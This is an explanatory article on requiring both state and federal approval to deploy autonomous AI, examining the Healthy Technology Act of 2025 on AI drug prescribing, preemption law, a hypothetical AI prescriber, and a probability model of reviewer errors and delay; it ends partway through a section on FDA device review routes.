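# Requiring Both State and Federal Approval to Deploy Autonomous AI

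## What dual approval means and the bill that proposes it

Under dual approval, a company may deploy an autonomous AI system only after both a state body and a federal body approve it. A system is autonomous if it takes consequential actions, such as issuing a prescription or driving a car, without a person approving each one. Dual approval is also called a dual-key rule, after locks that open only when two people turn separate keys. The issue arises mainly in the United States, where the federal government and the states share the regulation of medicine, vehicles and banking, and lawmakers have not settled which level of government should decide whether a machine may act on its own.

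Congress has not enacted a dual-approval rule for AI. The clearest proposal for one is the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238). It would let an AI system prescribe a drug if a state statute authorizes the system to do so and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines and medical devices, has allowed the system onto the market. The operative text is a single sentence, and most of the difficulties of dual approval appear when someone applies it to an actual consultation.

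### Products and practice

American health law customarily leaves medical products to federal regulators and medical practice to the states. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a pacemaker, a tablet or a program that reads X-rays, and for what use. State boards license doctors and nurses, and can limit, suspend or revoke the licences of those who work badly. Choosing an approved drug for a particular patient counts as practice, so no federal official checks the choice, and a doctor who gets it wrong answers to the state board and the courts.

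The current division of federal and state authority over medical devices dates from 1976. Before then, according to Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues (2026) in *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation*, the FDA had no power to review devices in advance and had to go to court after patients had been harmed. Some states wrote their own rules, and California required every new device to get state approval first. A federal committee under Theodore Cooper attributed 751 deaths and more than 10,000 injuries to devices over ten years. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments, which put the FDA in charge of reviewing devices before sale and barred states from imposing safety or effectiveness requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. States kept their authority over how clinicians use devices once they are on the market.

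A program that marks a suspicious shadow on a scan fits this scheme easily, because the program is a product and the doctor who looks at the mark is practising medicine. A program that questions a patient, picks a drug and sends the order to a pharmacy is a product that also practises medicine. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, attributes the difficulty to the range of tasks newer systems perform. The FDA built its approach to software around tools with a narrow task and measurable performance, whereas a generative model can interpret laboratory results, set doses and counsel patients, which sounds "less like a medical device and more like a human practitioner". Utah, which has let a company's AI renew prescriptions since January 2026, treats this as the practice of medicine and therefore as a matter for the state. Bressman reads the FDA's guidance as classifying the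 same software as a device.

Federal law also limits who may prescribe, and relies on the states to decide who qualifies. Section 503(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, lets a pharmacist dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", and refill it only if the prescriber has authorized the refill. Sara Gerke, a law professor who examined Utah's programme with two co-authors, reads the quoted words as requiring a licensed human. In an interview with the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, *Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems*, she distinguished whether the tool is a medical device from whether the federal Act allows an AI to prescribe at all. An AI could therefore pass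 device review and still have no legal power to write a prescription.

A dual-approval rule therefore requires two different kinds of permission. Federal clearance covers a product for its stated use and applies nationwide. Strictly, "clearance" refers to one of the FDA's review routes, but here it means any federal permission to market a device. A state licence covers whoever carries out the activity, applies within one state, and subjects the holder to continuing supervision.

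People still disagree about what it would mean to license software. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of US doctors, published a framework in October 2026 in which licensure means "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity", as distinct from a licence to practise medicine. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would instead create a new type of licensed health care provider, with the licence going to the company. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay comparing the two, notes that a state can examine and discipline a doctor and ask the doctor to explain a choice, while under the Cicero model the state could fine the company or take its licence, but software would still have made the decision.

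### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It is express when Congress writes it into a statute, as it did for medical devices in 1976, and implied when it applies without such a clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides implied preemption into field preemption, where federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state rules, and conflict preemption, where nobody could comply with both laws at once or the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve. An express clause does not rule out implied preemption, so a state rule that survives the wording of a federal statute can still be preempted for obstructing the statute's purpose.

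Federal law can also displace state law to different degrees. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states demand more. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law organization, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, under which states may adopt stricter pollution standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones. Congress usually creates a floor by combining a preemption clause with a savings clause that protects stricter state laws (Duke University, 2022). A federal ceiling stops states from demanding more. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) lists a state's interference with such a ceiling among the grounds on which the Supreme Court has found a conflict. The 1976 device clause works mostly as a ceiling, but the FDA may exempt a state requirement that is stricter than its own or that compelling local conditions call for.

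Dual approval fits neither description well. A floor lets a state add its own demands to a federal permission that is already complete, whereas under dual approval the permission is incomplete until the state agrees, because Congress has made the state's consent part of the federal test. A company would therefore struggle to argue that a state's outright refusal obstructs the federal law. Conditions that a state attaches to the software itself are harder to classify, because H.R. 238 does not amend the 1976 clause, which would still bar extra safety requirements for devices.

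### Ways to combine two regulators

With two possible approvers there are five basic arrangements.

| Arrangement | When the system may operate | Who can keep it out | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approvals required | State and federal bodies have both agreed | Either one | H.R. 238 |
| Either one enough | One of them has agreed | Neither acting alone | Partly, licences for drug wholesalers |
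| Federal only | The federal agency has agreed | The federal agency | Safety review of medical devices since 1976 |
| State only | The state has agreed | That state, within its borders | A state licence for AI providers |
| Neither | As soon as the company launches it | Nobody in advance; a court afterwards | Consumer health apps outside FDA review |

The second row is rare. Its closest match is in the same section of law that H.R. 238 would amend. A drug wholesaler needs a licence from the state it ships from, or a federal licence if that state has no licensing scheme. A company that the state has turned away cannot use a federal licence instead.

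The Cicero Institute offers state-only approval as a "fast-lane" for companies that would otherwise wait years for federal device approval. Gerke's objection applies directly to this route. A state can waive its own rules, but the waiver does not make an unreviewed device lawful under federal law, so the arrangement lasts only as long as the FDA chooses not to act. Even the arrangement in the last row leaves the states some power after deployment. Payne (2026) reports in *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* that in May 2026 Pennsylvania sued an AI company whose chatbot had imitated a doctor, alleging that this was the unlicensed practice of medicine.

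### The Healthy Technology Act of 2025

David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced H.R. 238 on 7 January 2025. The archive of AI legislation that holds AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) reproduces the whole text. After a section giving the short title, it adds one paragraph to section 503(b). For the purposes of that subsection, the term "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug" would include artificial intelligence and machine learning technology that meets two conditions:

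- (A) it is authorized "to prescribe the drug involved", and that authorization is "pursuant to a statute of the State involved"; and
- (B) it is "approved, cleared, or authorized under section 510(k), 513, 515, or 564".

The opening words limit the change to section 503(b), which defines a prescription drug as one that is unsafe except under the supervision of a licensed practitioner. Once an AI counts as a practitioner, its supervision satisfies the definition, and a drug could be prescribed and dispensed with the pharmacist as the only human clinician involved. The AI could also authorize refills, and its name would have to appear on the bottle as the prescriber.

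The bill changes only this subsection. The rules on free drug samples, a few paragraphs later, use a separate phrase about practitioners licensed to prescribe. Opioids and other controlled drugs come under another statute, the U.S. Code's *Prescriptions*, which separately requires a practitioner's prescription.

Clause (A) requires state approval for each drug, so a state could, as LegisLetter's *H.R. 238* notes, allow AI to prescribe some medicines and not others. AI cannot prescribe in a state that has not passed a statute authorizing it. Clause (B) requires federal approval through one of the FDA's main ways of allowing a device onto the market: clearance by comparison with a device already on sale (510(k)), classification of a new kind of device (513), full premarket approval (515) or emergency authorization (564). The clauses are joined by "and", which makes this a dual-approval rule.

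The bill has no performance standard for either approver to apply, no rules on which must go first or who pays when the AI harms someone, and no preemption clause. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's note to clients, suggests that the Act could displace state programmes such as Utah's by moving authority to a federal standard, then notes that clause (A) keeps a say for the states. The second point fits the text better, since states would keep their say but lose the ability to proceed without the FDA.

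Sources differ on whether the bill would change existing law or only clarify it. According to its official title, the U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) is a bill "to clarify" that AI can qualify as a practitioner, which implies that existing law might already allow it. Gerke describes it as a proposal to change the law. Bressman takes the middle view that the law is "at minimum, unsettled" until such a bill passes.

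Schweikert has tried this before. H.R. 206, the version from the previous Congress, had the same operative paragraph word for word (AGORA, *Healthy Technology Act of 2023*, 2023). That bill, like another from 2021, went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and then to its health subcommittee, where nothing further happened, according to Stewart's *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine* (2025). An article on the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) page from the Office of Rep. David Schweikert says the earlier bill "died in committee with no discussion".

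The 2025 bill is on course to lapse too. Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, lists its referral to Energy and Commerce as the latest action, and LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB238* (2025) found no companion bill. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Schweikert will not be in the House to introduce a fourth version. He gave up his seat to run for governor and lost in the primary, according to PBS's *Amish Shah wins Democratic congressional primary in Arizona*.

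The bill matters more as a draft that someone else may pick up than as pending law, and events have made it more relevant. When Stewart asked Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University, about it in February 2025, Parikh said it concerned "a piece of AI technology that doesn't exist yet". Utah's programme began eleven months later, and Parikh joined Gerke and other co-authors in criticizing it.

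### One AI prescriber under the bill's wording

Suppose that H.R. 238 is law and that a company sells Tern, a hypothetical AI that treats high blood pressure through a phone app. Tern records the patient's symptoms, medical history and home cuff readings, chooses from a few common drugs and sends a prescription to a pharmacy. No clinician reviews the individual case. Suppose also that Idaho has passed a law letting AI systems prescribe certain blood-pressure drugs.

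In the simplest case, the FDA has cleared Tern to prescribe those drugs, and the patient and the pharmacy are both in Boise. Tern then counts as a practitioner, and the pharmacist may fill the order. If either the state or the federal approval is missing, a pharmacist who fills the order breaks federal law, because section 503(b) treats a drug dispensed without a valid prescription as misbranded. The pharmacist therefore bears the immediate legal risk of a mistake about Tern's status.

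**A waiver in place of a statute.** Suppose Idaho's legislature had never passed that law, and Tern operated in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a state waives some of its rules for a supervised trial. Utah's works this way. A 2024 statute set up the programme and allowed temporary waivers, and a state office then signed an agreement with the company. A defender of the waiver would point to the words "pursuant to" and argue that the office acted under a statute, so its permission is pursuant to one.

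The counterargument is that the statute must authorize the AI to prescribe "the drug involved", and a general power to waive rules mentions no drugs. The defence is weaker still because, according to the abstract of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the developer, which is less than a grant of authority. The bill's title refers to technology "authorized by the State involved", a looser phrase than the one in clause (A), which suggests that the clause's narrower wording should carry some weight. An agency order that lists the drugs, issued under a statute that expressly gives the agency that decision, would probably qualify, but a promise of non-enforcement alone probably would not.

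The same wording may cover automatic approvals. According to Nonalgorithmic, version 2.1 of the Cicero model act gives the state 90 days to decide on an application, after which the company automatically receives a provisional licence based on its sworn attestation. If Idaho adopted that text with a suitable list of drugs, Tern could hold state authorization "pursuant to a statute" even though no official had examined it.

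**Which state is involved.** A patient lives in Spokane, Washington, opens the app there, and collects the tablets in Idaho. Tern's maker is based in a third state. Of the three states, only Idaho has authorized AI prescribing. States ordinarily treat care as taking place where the patient is, which would make Washington the state involved and the prescription invalid. But the section governs dispensing, which happens in Idaho. Quarles raises a related problem with Utah's renewals, which pharmacies in other states may receive without knowing whether their own state's law recognizes them.

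The same section of the Act is more exact about drug wholesalers. It names both the state the drug leaves and the state it enters, and requires a licence from the second if that state demands one. H.R. 238 refers only to "the State involved". If courts took that to mean the state of the pharmacy or of the company, an AI approved by a single permissive state could serve patients in any state, and the state approval requirement would lose most of its effect.

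**What the clearance must cover.** Suppose the FDA has never considered Tern as a prescriber, but cleared an earlier version that only read the cuff and flagged irregular heartbeats. Clause (B) requires that the technology have been approved, cleared or authorized under one of the listed sections, but does not add "to prescribe". Clause (A) does contain those words, which makes it hard to read them into clause (B). The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices, according to *Federal action could unlock AI's power for millions of patients* (Pearl, 2026), and *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) notes that the tools cleared so far mostly have narrow, well-defined tasks. Any of these devices would satisfy the federal half of the test as worded.

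Ordinary device law offers some protection, because a maker who turns a heartbeat monitor into a prescriber has changed the device's purpose and would normally need a new review. That protection depends on FDA enforcement, and the agency had taken no action over Utah's programme when Gerke and Bressman wrote. Parikh argues that even clearance for prescribing might prove little, because AI devices tend to reach the market on retrospective data from one or a few institutions, and called the bill's FDA condition "a little bit of a red herring". A state could fix the first problem in its own statute by authorizing only systems that the FDA has cleared to prescribe. It is less clear whether a state could demand better evidence than the FDA did, given the 1976 clause.

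**Emergency authorization.** Section 564 lets the FDA authorize a product during a declared emergency on less evidence than it would normally require. In a severe influenza season, for example, the agency might authorize Tern to recommend antiviral drugs. Clause (B) treats that authorization as equivalent to full premarket approval. Because Idaho's statute covers blood-pressure drugs, Tern would then appear to have both state and federal approval for them, though the FDA reviewed it only for influenza. The agency can attach conditions to an emergency authorization and might forbid other uses, but under the bill Tern's status depends on whether an authorization exists, not on its terms.

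**Withdrawal.** Both conditions are in the present tense, so Tern stops being a practitioner when either approval ends. It is less clear what happens to the prescriptions it has already written. If Tern prescribes a year of tablets in March and the FDA withdraws its clearance in June, a patient may ask for a refill in July. Section 503(b) allows refills that the prescriber authorized in the original prescription, and Tern was a lawful prescriber in March. A cautious pharmacist might still conclude that the prescriber must also be lawful when the refill is dispensed. Refusing the refill would cut off the patient's treatment without warning, while filling it would keep the patient on a drug chosen by a system that the FDA no longer clears.

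The pharmacist also has to learn of the withdrawal. Wholesalers must report any suspension or revocation of their licences to the federal government, which keeps a public database of licensed wholesalers. H.R. 238 sets up nothing similar for AI prescribers, even though it would rely on approvals from two governments, and either approval can lapse without the other government knowing.

In August Tern's maker replaces the underlying model. The bill confers practitioner status on "technology", which could mean a particular version, the product as sold or everything the company offers under that name, so it is unclear whether the status would carry over to the new model. A human prescriber keeps one licence while learning new things, but a device maker must return to the FDA if its product changes enough. An AI prescriber resembles both. The FDA issued draft guidance on managing AI devices over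 their lifetime in January 2025, and Parikh told Stewart that it was still unclear how the agency would monitor performance as algorithms evolve.

An update could also affect Tern's state approval. Idaho's statute covers AI systems as a class, so it would extend to the new model at once. If a neighbouring state had authorized Tern by version number, that authorization would not cover the new model. Tern could then be a practitioner in Idaho but not in the neighbouring state, even if the FDA had no objection to the update. The label on the bottle would not help a pharmacist tell which version wrote the prescription, because section 503(b) requires the prescriber's name but nothing that identifies the software version.

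## What a second approval does to errors and delay

Tern's maker needs approval from both Idaho and the FDA. Whether the second approval protects patients depends on how often each reviewer makes a mistake and whether both misjudge the same systems. A small probability model shows how much each factor matters. Its inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured how often the FDA or a state misjudges an AI prescriber.

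### From one reviewer to two

A reviewer can make a false approval, which lets an unsafe system through, or a false rejection, which turns a safe one away. Suppose a reviewer working alone approves an unsafe system with probability *a* = 0.2 and rejects a safe one with probability *b* = 0.1.

Now suppose two such reviewers must both approve a system, and their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more or less likely. The probability that both approve an unsafe system is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The probability that both approve a safe system is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so they reject 19% of safe systems. The second approval cuts false approvals by four-fifths, from 20% to 4%, and nearly doubles false rejections, from 10% to 19%.

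Reviewers of the same product rarely make mistakes independently. Suppose each reviewer has a chance *a* of approving an unsafe system and a chance *b* of rejecting a safe one. The correlation between their mistakes, *r*, ranges from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for reviewers who always make the same mistake. This correlation adds *ra*(1 − *a*) to the chance that both approve an unsafe system and subtracts *rb*(1 − *b*) from the chance that at least one rejects a safe system. If *a* is 20%, *b* is 10% and *r* is 0.5 instead of 0, false approvals rise from 4% to 12% and false rejections fall from 19% to 14.5%.

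If either approval is enough, the errors move the other way, and they go on moving as the number of reviewers grows.

| Rule | Unsafe system gets through | Safe system fails |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | *a* = 20% | *b* = 10% |
| Both must agree, independent | *a*² = 4% | 1 − (1 − *b*)² = 19% |
| Both must agree, correlation 0.5 | *a*² + *ra*(1 − *a*) = 12% | 1 − (1 − *b*)² − *rb*(1 − *b*) = 14.5% |
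| Either one enough, independent | 1 − (1 − *a*)² = 36% | *b*² = 1% |
| Any one of five enough, independent | 1 − (1 − *a*)⁵ = 67% | *b*⁵ = 0.001% |

The last row also matters for dual approval. If courts read "the State involved" in H.R. 238 loosely enough to let a company pick among five states, an unsafe system would have to get past only the FDA and any one of the five. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.67, or about 13%, compared with 4% when the company cannot choose its state.

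Compared with a single reviewer, requiring a second approval lowers the false approval rate by (1 − *r*)*a*(1 − *a*) and raises the false rejection rate by (1 − *r*)*b*(1 − *b*). If the reviewers are independent, false approvals fall by 16 percentage points and false rejections rise by 9. At a correlation of 0.5, the changes are 8 and 4.5 points. Correlation shrinks the benefit and the harm in the same proportion, and at *r* = 1 the second reviewer adds expense without changing any decisions.

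These percentages describe different groups, so comparing them requires knowing how many applicants are unsafe. If 100 of 1,000 applications are unsafe, one reviewer approves 20 unsafe systems and rejects 90 safe ones, while two independent reviewers approve 4 unsafe systems and reject 171 safe ones. Requiring the second approval therefore stops 16 more unsafe systems but blocks 81 more safe ones, about five for each unsafe system stopped. If only 10 of the 1,000 applications were unsafe, it would block about 56 safe systems for each unsafe one stopped.

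### Where the theory comes from

The case for duplicating regulators goes back to the political scientist Martin Landau, whose 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* opens with an airliner that lands safely despite a damaged rudder. The pilot could use other features of the aircraft to compensate because its designers had built in more than it strictly needed. Landau took the mathematics from John von Neumann, who had shown how to build a reliable machine out of unreliable parts. Landau wrote that it takes only "arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, 2022). If each part fails one time in ten, independently of the others, two parts both fail one time in a hundred and three all fail one time in a thousand.

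Landau aimed this at administrators who regarded overlap between agencies as waste. In *The Arrogance of Optimism*, he and Donald Chisholm later called efficiency the "most pernicious doctrine" ever imposed on public administration. He also argued that in an organization with the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected", as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). If a state refuses a system the FDA has cleared, both have a reason to look again, a signal that a lone regulator does not get. The error rates in the table leave out this benefit, which depends on somebody comparing the two decisions. H.R. 238 does not direct anyone to do that.

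Landau's argument assumes that parts fail independently and that any working part can do the job. The second assumption holds when reviewers need to stop an unsafe system, because one alert reviewer is enough, which makes the pair redundant in Landau's sense. It doesn't hold when they need to approve a safe system, because both must get it right, like workers on a production line where any one of them can ruin the product. Acquisition Talk calculates that a process with 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time produces a good result only 36.6% of the time. A company that needs approval from many bodies faces the same problem with every safe product it makes.

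In a 1986 paper, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied both errors by comparing a hierarchy, where a project must satisfy one evaluator after another, with a polyarchy, where any evaluator can accept it alone. Dual approval is a hierarchy with two levels. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they added committees that decide by a set degree of consensus and asked how many evaluators are worth having when each evaluation has a cost. As in the arithmetic above, the answer depends on circumstances, since a second screen is worthwhile when the pool of applicants is bad but wastes good projects when the pool is mostly sound. In their models, evaluators make honest mistakes at fixed rates and do not change their behaviour because someone else is also reviewing the project.

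Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, dropped that last assumption. In his game-theoretic model, a political principal, such as a legislature, chooses how many agencies to assign to a task. The agencies have their own policy preferences and choose how hard to work. Redundancy helps the principal when the agencies want something different from what the principal wants. It helps less if even one agency's preferences are close to the principal's. Several agencies can then do worse than one, because each leaves the effort to the others. Ting also found that a principal may not need a second agency if it can end the first one's jurisdiction.

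The result applies only loosely to federalism, because Congress cannot dismiss a state board or set its budget. It still implies that Congress gains from a state veto when it distrusts the FDA's judgement on AI. If Congress trusts the FDA, requiring a second approval may lead both reviewers to put in less effort.

### Two reviewers and one set of test data

For an AI system, the assumption most likely to fail is that the two reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose Tern's maker tested it only on patients who took their blood pressure correctly at home, but Tern gives dangerous advice when the cuff is too loose. If the company sends the same test results to the FDA and to Idaho, neither reviewer can find the fault from them, however carefully it reads.

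Engineers call this a common-cause failure. NASA's *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states that redundancy can never reduce the total chance of failure below the chance of the common cause. In the model, if the developer's data conceal the danger in 10% of unsafe systems and a single reviewer still approves 20% of unsafe systems overall, two reviewers would both approve 11.1%, three would all approve 10.1%, and a hundred would all approve 10%.

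The data may also affect the two errors differently, which is worse. Misleadingly good test results lead both reviewers to approve the same unsafe systems, so their false approvals become strongly correlated. Their false rejections can stay independent, because one may object to the labelling and the other to the company's insurance. With a correlation of 0.9 for false approvals and zero for false rejections, the pair approves 18.4% of unsafe systems, barely fewer than a single reviewer would, and rejects 19% of safe ones, as many as two fully independent reviewers would.

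No study appears to have measured the errors made under a rule requiring both state and federal approval of the same product. The nearest evidence comes from medicines, where the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) often judge the same drug for their own markets. Officials of the two agencies compared 107 applications from 2014 to 2016 and, according to a legal commentary co-written by Grégoire Paquet, found that the agencies had agreed on 91% of initial decisions and on 98% once companies had resubmitted or asked for re-examination. The FDA also found 95% agreement on generic drugs that both agencies reviewed between 2017 and 2020.

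High agreement can mean that both agencies are usually right or that they make the same mistakes. If every drug were good, two independent reviewers who each wrongly refused just under 5% would agree 91% of the time. Two reviewers who each refused 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their decisions, would agree just as often. The EMA has suggested that joint working groups on subjects such as biostatistics and cancer drugs may have contributed to the agreement, so the agencies' decisions are unlikely to be fully independent.

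In eight cases, the FDA at first rejected a drug that the EMA had approved, then later approved it, according to *EMA and FDA historically agree*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The agencies' final decisions differed on two drugs, both approved only in Europe. If companies had needed both approvals to sell in a single market, the second requirement would mostly have delayed drugs that were eventually approved. Those delays were not necessarily mistakes, because some of the resubmissions may have contained evidence that the FDA was right to wait for.

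Counts of approvals over a longer period appear to show less agreement. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, found 347 new drugs approved by both agencies between 2013 and 2023, 185 approved only by the FDA and 42 only by the EMA. These figures are not refusal rates, because a drug's maker may never have applied to the other agency.

A second reviewer can avoid relying on the shared data by collecting different evidence, for example by running its own test cases on Tern. It can also look for different faults. Suppose half of unsafe systems have a technical defect that only the FDA tests for, and the other half have a fault of clinical practice, such as failing to refer an emergency, that only the state tests for. If each reviewer misses 20% of the faults it tests for, the FDA alone would approve 60% of unsafe systems, and the two together would approve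 20%. That gain is far larger than any gain from redundancy in the table, and it depends on the reviewers testing for different faults, not on their being independent. However, if one reviewer misses a fault it tests for, the other will not catch it.

### Reviewers who rely on each other

A reviewer who knows that someone else is checking may check less. If each reviewer's false approval rate rises from 20% to about 45% and their errors are independent, the pair approves 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, of unsafe systems, the same share as one careful reviewer. This break-even rate is the square root of the original rate, *a*. If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 31%, so a much smaller lapse cancels the benefit.

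Slack reviewers often approve some applications without examining them. A reviewer who does this with 31% of applications and reads the rest with the usual care has a false approval rate of about 45%. Two independent reviewers working that way still reject 13% of safe systems, compared with 10% for one careful reviewer. The Cicero Institute's model act would write a version of this into law, because it would automatically grant a provisional licence for every application that an understaffed office fails to reach in time.

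If only the state becomes less careful, dual approval still stops unsafe systems at least as well as the FDA alone. Serious damage requires both to become less careful, which is plausible. The FDA might leave the system's conduct with patients to the state that licensed it, and the state might treat FDA clearance as proof that the system works.

Hospitals have used a similar system for decades, requiring two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomized trial from March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave simulated doses that contained planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs who checked separately caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been independent, the pairs would have caught about 89%. In the model above, this shortfall corresponds to a correlation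 of about 0.5 between the two nurses' misses.

All of the gain came from experienced nurses, who went from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. Nurses with under five years' experience did no better in pairs, and they caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a pair. The researchers attribute this to social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when working with others.

Double checks in a working hospital were weaker still. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, and the nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks were independent. In most of the others, one nurse gave the second information that could sway the answer. The mandatory checks had no significant association with fewer errors.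 Errors were less common when nurses double-checked by choice, possibly because they chose well which doses to check or because they took a voluntary check more seriously.

Other evidence points the same way but is not conclusive. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two checkers and 2.98 with one, a difference the researchers thought might not matter clinically. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found insufficient evidence that two checks are better than one. Nurses look for a wrong label or dose in a few minutes, whereas regulators weigh evidence over months and write down their reasons, so the effects will not be the same size for regulators. Priming probably will affect them too, because a state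 official who opens Tern's file after the FDA has announced its clearance already knows the first reviewer's answer.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the general case against piling on safeguards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which discusses hiring more guards for nuclear plants after the attacks of September 2001. He warned that guards may share a weakness, that each may rely on the others to be vigilant, and that managers who feel safer may take more risks. A pharmacist who sees that two governments have approved Tern might likewise stop questioning its prescriptions. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. The same reply holds for regulators, provided somebody checks whether they remain vigilant.

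### Reviews in sequence and in parallel

The delay depends partly on the order of the two approvals, which H.R. 238 leaves open. If the FDA takes twelve months and Idaho takes six, the reviews take eighteen months in sequence and twelve in parallel. Sequential review saves some work because the second reviewer reads only the 830 of the 1,000 applications above that the first approved. Parallel review has higher staff costs, but it guards against priming because neither reviewer knows the other's verdict while working.

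US law on addictive medicines shows how long a second approval can take. A new drug with potential for abuse needs FDA approval and then a decision by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) on how tightly to control it. The average gap between the two grew from 49 days in 1997–1999 to 238 days in 2009–2013, according to an opinion article quoted by Causes, a site that follows legislation. The article supported a bill to speed up the DEA, so its choice of periods may favour its case. However, RAPS's *House passes DEA reform bill* also describes waits of more than a year even after the DEA had received the FDA's recommendation. A law signed in 2015 gave the DEA 90 days to decide. It previously had no deadline, according to the pharmacy boards' association NABP. The epilepsy drug Briviact was the first to go through under the new limit, according to the RPM Report's *New Scheduling Schedule*.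 A deadline evidently can shorten the second step, and the statute that sets one has to say what happens when the agency misses it.

A regulator that agrees with an earlier approval does not necessarily reach its own decision faster. *FDA first to global follow-on* (2026) tracked cancer drugs that the FDA approved by a fast route and other regulators approved later, mostly on the basis of the same main trials. Five of Australia's 18 approvals matched the FDA's on every point the researchers compared. Those five took a median of 394 days to review, compared with 382 for the other 13. Five cases are too few to establish much, but they show no sign that the earlier approval sped up the later review.

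A second regulator costs money as well as time. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied public-private partnerships in China and found that overlapping bureaucracy was associated with higher compliance costs for contractors.

Delay matters more for software than for drugs, because a tablet stays the same for decades while an AI model may be out of date within months. Suppose Tern's maker finishes a new version every three months and each reviewer needs three months to assess it. Patients would always be one release behind if the reviews ran in parallel, and two behind if they ran in sequence. If each reviewer independently approves a safe version 90% of the time, the chance that four safe versions in a year all pass both reviewers at the first attempt is 0.81⁴, or 43%, compared with 66% for a single reviewer.

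Some of those releases will fix errors. If the company finds that Tern misjudges patients with kidney disease and writes a fix, every extra month of review leaves those patients with the faulty version, which adds to the harm that the second approval is meant to prevent. A rule could let urgent fixes go live at once and require review afterwards, but a company would then have a reason to describe ordinary updates as urgent.

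Companies can resubmit rejected systems, so the 19% of safe systems that two reviewers reject may only be delayed. Unsafe systems can be resubmitted too. If each attempt were independent, an unsafe system would have a 67% chance of passing a single reviewer within five tries and about an 18% chance of passing both on the same try. Reviewers remember earlier applications, which lowers both figures, but dual approval still compares better over repeated attempts than over a single one.

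### When the second approval pays

Let *q* be the share of applications that are unsafe, *H* the harm an unsafe system does if approved, *L* the loss when reviewers turn a safe one away, and *C* the cost of the second review per application, including delay. The second approval is worth having if

(1 − *r*) × [*q* × *a*(1 − *a*) × *H* − (1 − *q*) × *b*(1 − *b*) × *L*] > *C*.

With one application in ten unsafe, the bracket is positive only if *H* is more than about five times *L*. Below that ratio, a second approval does harm even when it is free and instant, and making the two reviews more independent cannot change that. Dual approval therefore suits systems whose failures would hurt patients much more than going without the system would. The case for it is weaker for an AI that renews blood-pressure tablets for people with no doctor nearby than for one that starts patients on blood thinners.

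Above the threshold, whether a second approval helps depends on how independent the reviewers are and how much delay the second review adds. If *H* is 20 and *L* is 1, a safe system does one unit of good over its working life, and a single reviewer produces a net benefit of 0.41 per application. Without extra delay, two independent reviewers produce 0.65 and two with a correlation of 0.5 produce 0.53. If the second review uses up a quarter of the system's working life, which is six months for software that the company replaces after two years, the net benefit falls to 0.49 for the independent pair and 0.40 for the correlated pair, slightly worse than one reviewer. When test data makes systems look safer than they are, so that false approvals correlate at 0.9 and false rejections are uncorrelated, two reviewers produce only 0.36 even without delay.

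The analysis above assumes that the state examines the system. Under Idaho's class-wide statute, no state official examines Tern. Idaho's false approval rate for individual systems in the class is therefore 100% and its false rejection rate is zero, so requiring both approvals produces the same errors as requiring the FDA's alone.

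## What federal device review tests in an autonomous system

How much a state's approval can add depends on what the FDA has already examined. The FDA routes that H.R. 238 accepts require very different amounts of evidence.

### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely decides the route.

| Route | Type of device | What the maker must show | Usual evidence |
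|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk, similar to one already on sale | Substantial equivalence to the earlier device | Laboratory tests and comparisons, with clinical data if the differences call for them |
| De Novo classification | Low to moderate risk, with no similar predecessor | That general rules and rules specific to the device make it reasonably safe and effective | Performance tests, often with a clinical study |
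| Premarket approval | High risk | Reasonable safety and effectiveness on the device's own evidence | Clinical trials and a review of manufacturing |

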